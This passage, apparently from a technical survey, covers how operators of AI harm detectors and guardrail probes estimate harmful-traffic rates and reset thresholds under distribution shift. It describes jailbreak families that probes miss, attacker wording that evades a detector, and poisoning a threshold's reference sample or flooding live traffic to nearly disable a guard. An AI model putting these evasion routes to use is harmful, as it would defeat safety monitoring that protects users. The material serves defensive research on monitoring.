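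If the operator can label a random sample of the new traffic, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the flag-rate formula. It takes the flag rate and subtracts the average difference between flag and label in that sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance is lower in large samples. With 1,000 such labels and a true base rate of 5%, its 95% interval is about ±0.76 percentage points, compared with ±0.84 for the flag-rate formula and ±1.35 for the labels alone. Lee and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labels come from traffic with a different mix, so the flag-rate formula is the better choice for old held-out data.

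*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the classifier's error rates beside any corrected estimate and stating which sources of randomness the interval covers. For a harm detector, the report should also give the date of the held-out labels, because the interval assumes that recall and the false-positive rate have not changed since then.

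## How estimates of the harmful share go wrong

When harmful content is rare, even a small change in the false-positive rate since the operator measured it can exceed the base rate. The cases below use the example detector at a true base rate of 0.1%, or 100 harmful requests per 100,000.

### Small errors and a rare class

At its threshold of 2.33, the detector flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flag rate is 1.089%, from which the flag-rate formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.1%. Now suppose the false-positive rate has changed, but the operator still uses 1% in the formula.

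| Actual false-positive rate | Flag rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.889% | −0.12% |
| 1.0% | 1.089% | 0.10% |
| 1.2% | 1.289% | 0.32% |

At a true base rate of 0.1%, the estimate more than triples if the false-positive rate is really 1.2% instead of the assumed 1%, and turns negative if it is really 0.8%. Each error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate moves the estimate by about 0.11 points. Harmless scores need to rise by only 0.07, less than a tenth of their standard deviation, to push the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2%. The same rise would hardly matter at a true base rate of 5%, where the estimate would be 5.2%. Errors in recall are also much less serious. At a base rate of 0.1%, the estimate would be 0.09% if recall were really 80% instead of 90%.

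Sampling error alone can be larger than the base rate. With 10,000 requests and exactly known error rates, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points, and about one estimate in five is negative. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 points takes about 1.4 million requests. If the operator also has to measure the false-positive rate, limiting the error from that measurement to 0.01 points takes about 1.2 million labelled harmless items.

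Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, and then applied the flag-rate correction. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

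Setting a negative estimate to zero gives a possible value but hides a possible sign that the detector's error rates have changed. If the interval extends above zero, chance alone may explain the negative estimate. If the whole interval is below zero, the detector must now flag at least one of the two classes less often than the old false-positive rate, so the old error rates no longer apply.

A sudden rise in the estimate may also be an error. Dobi and colleagues point out that for rare violations, labelling errors mostly push an uncorrected measure upwards. When Pinterest's measure jumps, the team relabels the same items and sends the positives that most affect the result to experts. If the labelling model is biased, the team remeasures its error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. The team selects the items for measuring those rates with the same sampling scheme as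 the daily estimate, because the model's error rates on a convenient test set can differ from its error rates on the content users see.

Counting flags at a stricter threshold also helps. At a threshold of 3.09, the 0.07 rise in harmless scores increases the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.126%, and the estimated harmful share is 0.14% instead of 0.32%. But a stricter threshold misses more of any new attack that scores low.

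### Evasion looks like a fall in harm

Suppose attackers find a new wording that scores 1.5 on average, and all harmful requests now use it. The base rate is still 0.1%, but the detector catches only 20% of these requests, so the flag rate falls from 1.089% to 1.019%. The formula still assumes 90% recall, so it gives a base rate of about 0.02%.

An operator who sets the threshold to minimize expected loss would then move it the wrong way. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the loss-minimizing threshold is 2.44 at a base rate of 0.1% but 2.87 at 0.02%. At 2.87, the detector catches only 9% of the new requests. If the operator repeats the estimate at each new threshold, using recall and false-positive rates from the old labelled data, the error grows.

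| Threshold in use | New requests caught | Estimated base rate | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 20% | 0.022% | 2.87 |
| 2.87 | 9% | 0.011% | 3.06 |
| 3.06 | 6% | 0.008% | 3.13 |

The threshold eventually settles at about 3.19, where the detector catches less than 5% of the new requests.

This feedback adds only a modest loss. Per 100,000 requests, the total loss is equivalent to about 9,000 false alarms at a threshold of 2.44 and 9,600 at 3.19, compared with 10,000 with no detector. The detector ranks the new requests so poorly that no threshold would do much better. The greater danger is that estimated harm falls by four fifths, which gives the operator no reason to look for the new attacks.

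Always counting flags at 2.33, whatever threshold is in use, would stop the loop after one step, but the first estimate would still be wrong. A safer rule is to let an unlabelled estimate lower the threshold but to require fresh labels before raising it. If the estimate rises because the false-positive rate has gone up to 1.2%, and not because more requests are harmful, this rule would lower the threshold to about 2.12, and the detector would flag 2% of harmless requests. But reviewers would see those false alarms, and they would not see missed attacks. An operator with a fixed false-positive budget avoids the loop, because the estimated base rate does not affect the threshold.

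In the extreme case, the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged conversations handled by automated transaction agents and had a recall of roughly 20%. In one test, the model flagged no failures. According to the paper, no correction can recover the true failure rate from such a result, and even setting an upper limit on that rate requires independent human labels.

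### Choosing the wrong stability assumption

Any estimate made without new labels has to assume that something measured on the old data still holds. Wu and Resnick compare two such assumptions. The first is that the class-conditional score distributions are stable, which the flag-rate formula and histogram matching rely on. The second is that the calibration curve is stable, so an item with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. Under the second assumption, the operator converts each new score to a probability with the old curve and averages the results.

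They tested both on simulated data, with 20,000 items before the change and 20,000 after it. The class-conditional distributions were stable in half the simulations, and the calibration curve was stable in the other half. Each half included a strong classifier and a weak one. To fit the old calibration curve, they labelled up to 200 items in each of ten score bands. The table gives the true share of positive items after the change and the average estimate under each assumption.

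| What was really stable | Classifier | True share | Assuming stable class-conditional distributions | Assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional distributions | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Class-conditional distributions | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it estimated a harmful share of 24% when the true share was 60%, and 98% when the true share was 33%. The 95% interval around the 24% estimate was 22.6% to 25.7%, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the assumption is right.

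Assuming that the old calibration curve still holds limits how far the estimate can move, because an average of old probabilities must stay within the curve's range. If the curve runs from 20% to 60%, every estimate will fall between those values, however the traffic changes. Assuming stable class-conditional distributions instead amplifies changes in the scores and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

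A short calculation shows why a stronger classifier makes the choice less important. Suppose the operator uses only the flags. Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate, π the old base rate and F the old flag rate. The squared correlation between flag and label in the old data is

ρ² = (r − f)² π(1 − π) / [F(1 − F)].

If the base rate changes but the class-conditional distributions are stable, the estimate from the old calibration curve changes by ρ² times the true change. If the calibration curve is stable instead, the estimate from the flag-rate formula changes by 1/ρ² times the true change. The two estimates agree for a perfect classifier, where ρ² is 1, because the classifier's output always matches the label.

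ρ² depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. For the example detector, it is 0.83 at an old base rate of 20% but only 0.07 at 0.1%. If the old base rate was 0.1% and the flag rate rises from 1.09% to 1.45%, the new base rate is 0.5% assuming stable class-conditional distributions, but 0.13% assuming a stable calibration curve. When harms are rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 is as sensitive to the choice of assumption as a weak classifier is when harms are common.

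The choice of assumption also reversed the order of Reddit and Twitter/X in Wu and Resnick's study of toxic comments, which covered YouTube too. They matched comments to 15,564 news stories and took the same number from each platform for each story, so that a controversial story could not count for more on one platform than on another. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform, with five votes per comment. The estimated toxic share for all of 2022 was 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit.

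They lean towards assuming a stable calibration curve for this task. When Perspective API changed in May 2022, the estimates that relied on this assumption stayed fairly steady while the others dropped sharply, and it was unlikely that toxicity had really fallen so suddenly on all three platforms. This is weak support, though, because averaging old probabilities dampens every change, including real ones.

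They also suggest running two independent classifiers. If one assumption gives similar estimates with both classifiers and the other does not, the first is more plausible. A second labelled sample from later traffic is a more direct test, since it shows which property stayed the same.

How the labels arise can also suggest what stays stable. A disease causes its symptoms, so the symptoms may stay the same when the disease spreads. Readers judge a comment toxic based on its words, which fits a stable calibration curve better. Harm detection can resemble either case. If the policy defines harm by the text alone, the label follows from the words. But a group of attackers who write in a consistent way may be more like a disease with fixed symptoms.

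### Correcting the base rate when the inputs have changed

Correcting a frozen model for a new mix of classes can make it worse if the inputs have changed too. In the clearest example, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 frozen image models on white blood cells. For each model, they trained a small classifier on images from one source and applied it to three other datasets from different laboratories and imaging equipment. Macro-F1, the average F1 score over five cell types, was at least 0.98 on the original source but 34% to 72% lower on the others.

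They then resampled each of the three new datasets to six different mixes of cell types and applied BBSE, the confusion-matrix method, to correct for the mix. The correction lowered average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by a mean of 0.035.

The main reason is that BBSE relied on a confusion matrix from the original source, and the classifiers made different mistakes on the new images. On one dataset, one model's classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. An estimate based on the old matrix would count many of those as real neutrophils. The choice of measure also contributed, because BBSE shifts predictions towards common types at the expense of rare ones, while macro-F1 weights every type equally.

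Sharma and Tapadiva got better results by rescaling the features with statistics from the new images, giving each predicted cell type equal weight. This raised average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, with a mean gain of 0.059. Adding BBSE reduced the mean gain slightly, to 0.055, so a wrong class mix was not the main problem.

This evidence comes from images of cells, and every cell type made up at least 1% of each mix. It does not show how often the same error occurs in harm detectors. But an outdated confusion matrix is enough to cause the error, and a harm detector's matrix could become outdated when its users switch to a new language or format.

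### Confused categories

The flag-rate formula divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, so Chen and colleagues require that difference to be nonzero. Even a nonzero difference, if small, magnifies errors in the flag rate. If a detector flags 12% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate moves the estimated harmful share by 5 percentage points.

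A guard with several categories can have the same problem even if it separates harmful from harmless content well. Suppose a guard confuses harassment with hate speech:

| True category | Labelled harmless | Labelled harassment | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Harassment | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Inverting the confusion matrix magnifies small errors when the matrix is nearly singular, as it is here because two of its columns are almost the same. If 3% of traffic is harassment and 3% is hate speech, the guard labels 3.79% of items as harassment and 3.49% as hate speech. If 0.1% of all items then move by chance from the hate-speech label to the harassment label, the estimate changes from 3% each to 5% harassment and 1% hate speech.

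Large swings between two categories whose total barely changes are a sign of this problem. In the example, the total is 6% both times, so the operator can merge the categories and report only the total. Merging is safe here because the guard labels 10% of each category as harmless. If the guard missed one category more often than the other, a change in their mix would change the recall of the merged class. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) makes the general point that prior shift can fail for a merged class even if it holds for each of the original categories.

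If the operator needs separate figures, each should come with an interval showing how uncertain it is. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, compute such intervals without inverting the confusion matrix. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the matrix and every observed label share, then keep all non-negative class weights compatible with those intervals. Linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints, finds the lowest and highest possible weight for each class. They prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method based on Gaussian elimination, whenever that method gives an answer.

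Their confidence level is valid for finite samples, but only under prior shift. An operator can partly check this assumption by looking for a set of weights that fits the constraints. If there is none, either the assumption is false or one of the intervals is wrong. As with the histogram check, passing does not confirm prior shift.

### Miscalibrated probabilities

Maximum likelihood needs calibrated probabilities, and at a low base rate they must be very accurate. At a base rate of 0.1%, an item that the example detector flags has an 8.3% chance of being harmful. If the detector reported 12% instead but was otherwise accurate, EM would estimate a base rate of 0.48% on unchanged traffic, almost five times the true value.

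The operator can detect this error by running EM on a random sample of the old traffic, where it should return the old base rate. The probabilities can pass this test and still be inaccurate on new traffic. In the blood-cell study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on the original source but 35 points on the new datasets. Temperature scaling fitted to the original source reduced the gap only to about 32 points.

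Sharma and Tapadiva reduced the gap much further, to about 9 points, with 32 labelled images from a new dataset. A harm detector would need far more than 32 random items, because at a base rate of 0.1% most samples of that size would contain no harmful items.

### New categories and missing labels

The confusion matrix does not include categories that were absent from the labelled data. Suppose the guard from the previous section, which labels requests as harmless, fraud or violence, now receives traffic that is 92% harmless, 4% fraud, 2% violence and 2% a new kind of harm. It labels 70% of the new kind as harmless, 20% as fraud and 10% as violence. BBSE would estimate 93.4% harmless, 4.4% fraud and 2.2% violence, which puts the total harmful share at 6.6% instead of 8%.

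Nothing in this result looks wrong, because all the shares are positive and add up to 100%, and three unknown shares can fit three equations exactly. The histogram check for prior shift might miss the new category too. Some methods add an unknown class to the model, but they still assume the known classes have not changed. Reviewers have to read examples to learn what the new category is and whether the policy forbids it.

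Teams that label only flagged requests may never see the harmful ones their detector misses. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would review 1,089 of every 100,000 requests and confirm that 90 are harmful. The detector's recall appears to be 100% because their data includes only the harmful requests it caught. If attackers then switch to new wording that the detector mostly misses, reviewers confirm only about 20 harmful requests, and recall still appears to be 100%. The confirmed count is therefore a lower limit on harm, and a fall in it may mean less harm or worse detection.

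Statistical corrections for selective labelling need some labels from every part of the traffic. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) evaluates predictions when only selected items have labels and the population also changes. Its method assumes that the recorded features explain which items get labels, that every kind of item has some chance of getting one, and that the old and new populations overlap. Labelling only flagged items breaks the second assumption, because traffic below the threshold never gets labels. In simulations, the method worked reasonably well when labels became scarce in one region, but its bias grew when an unrecorded factor affected both the labelling and the outcome, or when the outcome for a given item changed.

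Pinterest's sampling scheme avoids this problem. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight of

(number of views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε).

The constants ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect an item's chance of selection, and the small constant ε keeps that chance above zero even for items with very low scores. The risk score is never used as a label.

Random checks below the threshold can still require many labels. After the switch to the new wording, about 80 of the 99,000 unflagged requests are harmful. An operator would have to label about 3,700 random unflagged requests for a 95% chance of finding even one of them. A language model could do most of the labeling cheaply, but with a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would also produce about four false alarms, so people would have to check its positives.

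### Methods that relax the assumptions

Some researchers have asked how well the estimators work when prior shift is only approximately true. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum likelihood tolerates a small share of arbitrary items. Let λ be the share of new items that fit none of the known classes, n the number of new items and k the number of known classes. If the model of the known classes is exact, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

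C × (total error in the class shares)² ≤ λ + [k log(n/k) + ξ] / n,

where C depends on how distinct the classes are. The result holds whatever the unfamiliar items look like, and it supports the earlier finding by Saerens and colleagues that EM was more robust than the confusion-matrix method.

For rare harms, however, the guarantee is too loose. Suppose only 0.01% of items are unfamiliar and n is very large. The guarantee then allows a total error of 1 percentage point even if C is 1, and C is far smaller in the proof. With two classes, that means the base rate could be off by 0.5 points, which is five times its true value if that value is 0.1%. The estimator is also designed to recover the shares of the known classes as if the unfamiliar items were absent. If those items are a new form of attack, a perfectly robust estimate would leave them out of the harmful share.

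Another approach lets the base rate change differently in different groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes rarer among younger people, from 20% to 10%, and more common among older people, from 40% to 50%. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate stays at 30%, so a correction based on the overall rate changes nothing. The paper's Conditional Probability Shift Model assumes that the distribution of symptoms stays the same among people with the same disease status and age group, and it estimates each group's new rate with a version of EM. A chatbot operator could group by language or country instead.

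They tested the model on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, resampled so that disease rates rose only among older patients. In one test, chronic lung disease started at 5% in both age groups and rose to 75% among older patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the two classes, was 0.51 without correction, 0.63 with ordinary EM and 0.80 with their model. Their model's advantage over SEES, another method that allows group-specific changes, was less consistent. When the disease started at 20% and rose by 70 percentage points among older patients, SEES scored slightly higher, 0.855 against 0.845.

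These tests favoured the model because the researchers built the shift to fit its main assumption. They leave robustness to small violations of that assumption for future work. The model also doesn't address evasion, which changes how harmful items look within a group. Splitting rare harmful traffic into groups leaves fewer examples in each, which would worsen the sampling problem.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of approximate prior shift. It combines changes in the class mix with natural changes in how each class looks, which the researchers call relaxed label shift. The benchmark has 560 pairs of old and new datasets covering images, tables and text, including a toxicity dataset whose parts represent different demographic groups.

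One study tested 13 methods for adapting a classifier to new data and found that many did worse than no adaptation when the class mix changed sharply. The methods did better when they also balanced the classes during training, using predicted labels for the new data, and adjusted the final probabilities to match an estimate of the new class mix. Together, these two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the mix changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the mix stayed the same. On the text datasets, the best overall choice was an ordinary classifier trained only on the old data, with its probabilities adjusted for the estimated mix. This is encouraging for operators of frozen detectors, because the adjustment needs no retraining.

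The blood-cell study and *RLSbench* had opposing results, partly because they used different measures. *RLSbench* mainly reports accuracy, which improves when a correction favours common classes, but the same correction can lower macro-F1. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare harms, since at a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *RLSbench* also found that the quality of the estimated mix depended on how the classes had changed, and it warns practitioners not to assume that a benchmark represents their own application. For a harm detector, that means checking the estimated harmful share against labels from current traffic before using it to raise a threshold.

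## Resetting the threshold when harmless traffic changes

Almost everything a detector scores is harmless, and this harmless traffic changes whenever a service gains new users or features. If people start using a chatbot for security coursework, for example, more harmless requests will resemble attacks. Most such changes are covariate shift, because the correct label for any given request stays the same. Whether the operator should move the threshold depends on how accurate the scores are and on whether the goal is to minimise cost or to keep false positives within a set limit.

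### What covariate shift does to a score

If every score equals p(harmful|x), the true probability that the item is harmful, covariate shift changes neither the scores nor the threshold that minimizes expected loss, but error rates can still change a great deal. Suppose a service gets 900 ordinary requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and 100 security questions, of which 5% are harmful. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the operator should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, which includes all the security questions. The false-positive rate is then 9.6%. If the mix changes to 700 ordinary requests and 300 security questions, the false-positive rate rises to 29%, but flagging every security question still minimizes expected loss. An operator with a 10% limit on the false-positive rate would have to stop flagging some of them, even though this would increase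 expected loss.

Real scores are correct only on average over the items that share a score, and covariate shift can change that average. Wu and Resnick write the calibration curve as

p(harmful | score s) = the sum over all items x of p(harmful | x) × p(x | score s).

Covariate shift keeps the first factor fixed but can change the second, the mix of items behind each score. Among requests that score 0.7, 10% of those about locks and 90% of those about explosives are harmful. Half of these requests are harmful when the two topics are equally common, but only 18% are when nine in ten are about locks. An operator who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm should flag every request at 0.7 in the first case and none in the second.

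Wu and Resnick note that the calibration curve would not change if each score belonged to only one possible input. But a text detector gives similar scores to many different texts, so an operator who relies on an old curve is also assuming that the mix of texts at each score has stayed the same.

### A threshold from fresh harmless traffic

An operator with a false-positive budget α does not need the calibration curve. The false-positive rate depends only on how harmless items score, so a sample of current harmless traffic is enough to reset the threshold:

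1. Collect m recent harmless items that played no part in training.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold equal to the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, and flag anything that scores higher.
4. Measure recall at the new threshold on labelled harmful items.

With 1,000 harmless items and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new harmless item's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 gaps around the sorted scores, and ten of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same rule for choosing a quantile. The argument works for any distribution of scores, as long as the sample and the new items come from the same traffic.

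Suppose the mean harmless score of the example detector rises by 0.5 while harmful scores stay the same. At the old threshold of 2.33, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. In 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, false alarms rise from 990 to about 3,360. Raising the threshold to 2.83 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but recall falls from 90% to 78% because harmful and harmless scores now overlap more. By the ROC test, resetting the threshold is enough only if the operator can accept 78% recall.

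Keeping the full budget may not be the best response. The old threshold minimized the weighted total of errors if a miss counted as much as 15 false alarms. With the same weighting and base rate, the threshold that minimizes this total is now 2.66, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% and recall of 83%.

Harmless scores can also move because the chatbot has changed. A new version of the model can shift every probe score even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their 1% thresholds fixed through updates of public language models. In 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. It fell by more than half in one, where recall also dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case, so an operator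 who monitored only AUROC would have missed these changes.

In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reset the threshold, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Rescoring the stored prompts from the original calibration worked as well as using fresh ones. The operator can reuse stored prompts after a model update because they are still typical of the traffic, but needs new prompts when the traffic has changed.

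### Curated prompts and real users

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts, which can be a poor substitute for real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the difference for four detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
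- GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights.
- HiddenDetect uses activations related to refusing a request.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier that they trained on MTK's reference prompts.

They also included perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, as a simple baseline. They ran everything on four chat models, with attacks from twelve families: SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three versions of PAP.

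For each combination, they set a threshold that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. The table gives the false-positive rate on the ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
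| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK had a false-positive budget of 5%, but its actual rate was 12% to 27%. On harmless prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the budget. The small calibration sample explains little of this. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than when they calibrated it on Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

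Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that some of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, so a threshold set on them was too low for prompts from other sources. An operator should avoid calibrating on a source that also supplied training data, even if the two sets share no prompts.

Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts corrected MTK's false-positive rate, which was then between 3.2% and 5.4% on new harmless ToxicChat prompts. But its average recall over the twelve families fell from 97% to 57% on Llama 2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama 3. Much of the high recall at the old thresholds had depended on a false-positive rate well above the budget.

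The averages conceal families that MTK almost never caught at the new threshold, even though it ranked them well overall:

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% |

A detector can have a high AUROC on a family of attacks and still catch almost none of them if the family's scores lie close together. If every attack in a family scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would miss them all. SAA on Llama 2 comes close to this, with recall rising from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure because the overall ranking is good. But for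 an operator who cannot exceed a 5% false-positive rate, it is a ranking failure, because no threshold within that limit catches most of these attacks.

The original SAA prompts all contained the same request, so the researchers built another 850 with different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, so the low recall was not limited to the original request.

They also tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, which changes the scores and not just the threshold. On Llama 3, SAA recall rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, SAA recall fell from 44% to 32%, and average recall for the others fell from 47% to 10%. Perplexity was a simpler remedy for SAA. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even with a 1%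 budget, but was much weaker on most other attacks.

At a 1% budget, the best of the four internal detectors on any model caught 42% of attacks on average. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, so recall may be lower against attackers who do. Many attack prompts would not have produced a dangerous answer, so the share of prompts flagged does not measure how much harm the detectors prevent.

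*SpecGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers in language models, had the same threshold problem. When the task changed from mathematics or code to summarisation, it could still separate triggered from normal inputs, but the scores of normal inputs shifted. The paper recommends calibrating the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for every dataset.

### How many harmless items the operator needs

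A threshold set from a small sample is imprecise even when the traffic has not changed. With 200 harmless items and a 5% false-positive budget, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate will be between about 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of samples. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) found nearly the same spread in practice. Across 20 random splits of 1,000 items, with 200 for setting a 5% threshold and 800 for testing it, the measured rates ran from 2.4% to 8.6%.

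The relative error is much larger at a 1% budget because only a few items lie near the threshold. The table shows how much the true rate would vary from sample to sample and how this would affect the example detector's recall.

| Harmless items | Threshold | False-positive rate (95% of samples) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% | 72% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% | 85% to 93% |
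| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% | 89% to 91% |

The quantile rule meets the budget on average over many samples, but any single threshold has a substantial chance of exceeding it. An operator who wants to be confident about one particular threshold has to set it higher. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes this as a modification of the usual quantile. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, gives an exact version for detectors that look for defects in manufactured parts. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most α, the operator uses the k-th highest of m scores, where k is the largest number that satisfies

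P(at least k of m items are in the top α of harmless scores) ≥ 0.95.

The number of items in the top α follows a binomial distribution. For 1,000 items and a 1% budget, k is 5, so the operator uses the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The average false-positive rate is then about 0.5%. This stricter threshold gives extra confidence but lowers the example detector's recall from 90% to about 85%.

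The formula also gives a minimum sample size. If the true false-positive rate were α, the chance of finding no false alarm among m harmless items would be (1 − α)^m. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below α, this chance has to be below 5%, which requires

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

Deng calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes 299 harmless items with no false alarms, and that an operator with a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. Having no false alarms on 200 items shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

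These figures assume that items are independent, so Deng recommends treating a group of related items as one unit. For a chatbot, that could mean taking one request per account.

A large sample does not help either if it comes from the wrong traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that measures how similar one text is to another. For each of two models, a threshold produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies, which would normally suggest a false-positive rate below about 1.6%. With new request templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. For the first model, moving to this stricter threshold had also reduced the real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1. More replies in the old format would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed the higher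 false-positive rate on the new traffic.

### Harmful items in the harmless sample

Recent traffic contains some harmful requests, so an operator who treats all of it as harmless will set the threshold too high. Suppose the operator sets the example detector to flag 1% of all requests. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the effect is tiny, and recall is still 89%. If 1% are harmful, the threshold rises to 2.84, the real false-positive rate is only 0.2%, and recall falls to 78%. If 10% are harmful, all of the flagged requests are harmful, and recall falls to 10%. An operator who resets the threshold this way during a wave of attacks would therefore catch a smaller share of them.

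Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that contamination usually makes a detector too cautious about raising alarms. If n₀ items in the sample are harmless and n₁ are harmful,

false-positive rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − m₁),

where m₁ is the average share of the sample's harmful items that score at or below the threshold. With 990 harmless items, 10 harmful ones and a 1% budget, m₁ is about 0.22 for the example detector and the bound is 0.2%, which matches the calculation above. The result reverses if harmful items tend to score lower than harmless ones, as might happen if attackers optimised their prompts against the detector.

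Deleting the highest scores without checking them also removes harmless items that happen to score high. If the operator deletes the top 3% of the sample when only 1% is harmful, the example detector's false-positive rate becomes about 3% instead of 1%. Bashari and colleagues found that such trimming could push false positives well above the budget on real data.

They solve this by having people label the highest-scoring items and removing only the harmful ones. This needs few labels because only the highest scores determine the threshold. In a sample of 1,000 requests with a 1% base rate, the 50 highest scores would include nearly all of the ten harmful requests. Leaving in a harmful request with a lower score has almost no effect on the threshold.

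Deliberate contamination is more dangerous. Shire and Kim put ten harmful prompts with very high scores into a reference sample of 1,000 and reset the threshold to flag 1%. Those ten prompts made up the entire 1%, so the threshold ended up above every harmless prompt's score. The probes then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who could add prompts to the stored sample could nearly disable the detector.

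Automatically resetting the threshold from live traffic creates a similar risk, because anyone can send traffic. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of unlabelled traffic above the threshold the same before and after a model update. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both times. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, recall fell to between 20.5% and 32%. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the service with obvious attacks before sending the ones they want to get through. Reviewing the highest scores before each reset and limiting how many requests any account contributes would make that harder.

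### Reweighting old labels

Fresh harmless items are easy to find, but fresh harmful ones are rare, so an operator may want to reuse old labelled data to estimate recall on the new mix of traffic. Importance weighting does this by giving each old item the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more common that kind of item has become. Under covariate shift the labels still apply, so weighted averages over the old data estimate the corresponding averages on new traffic.

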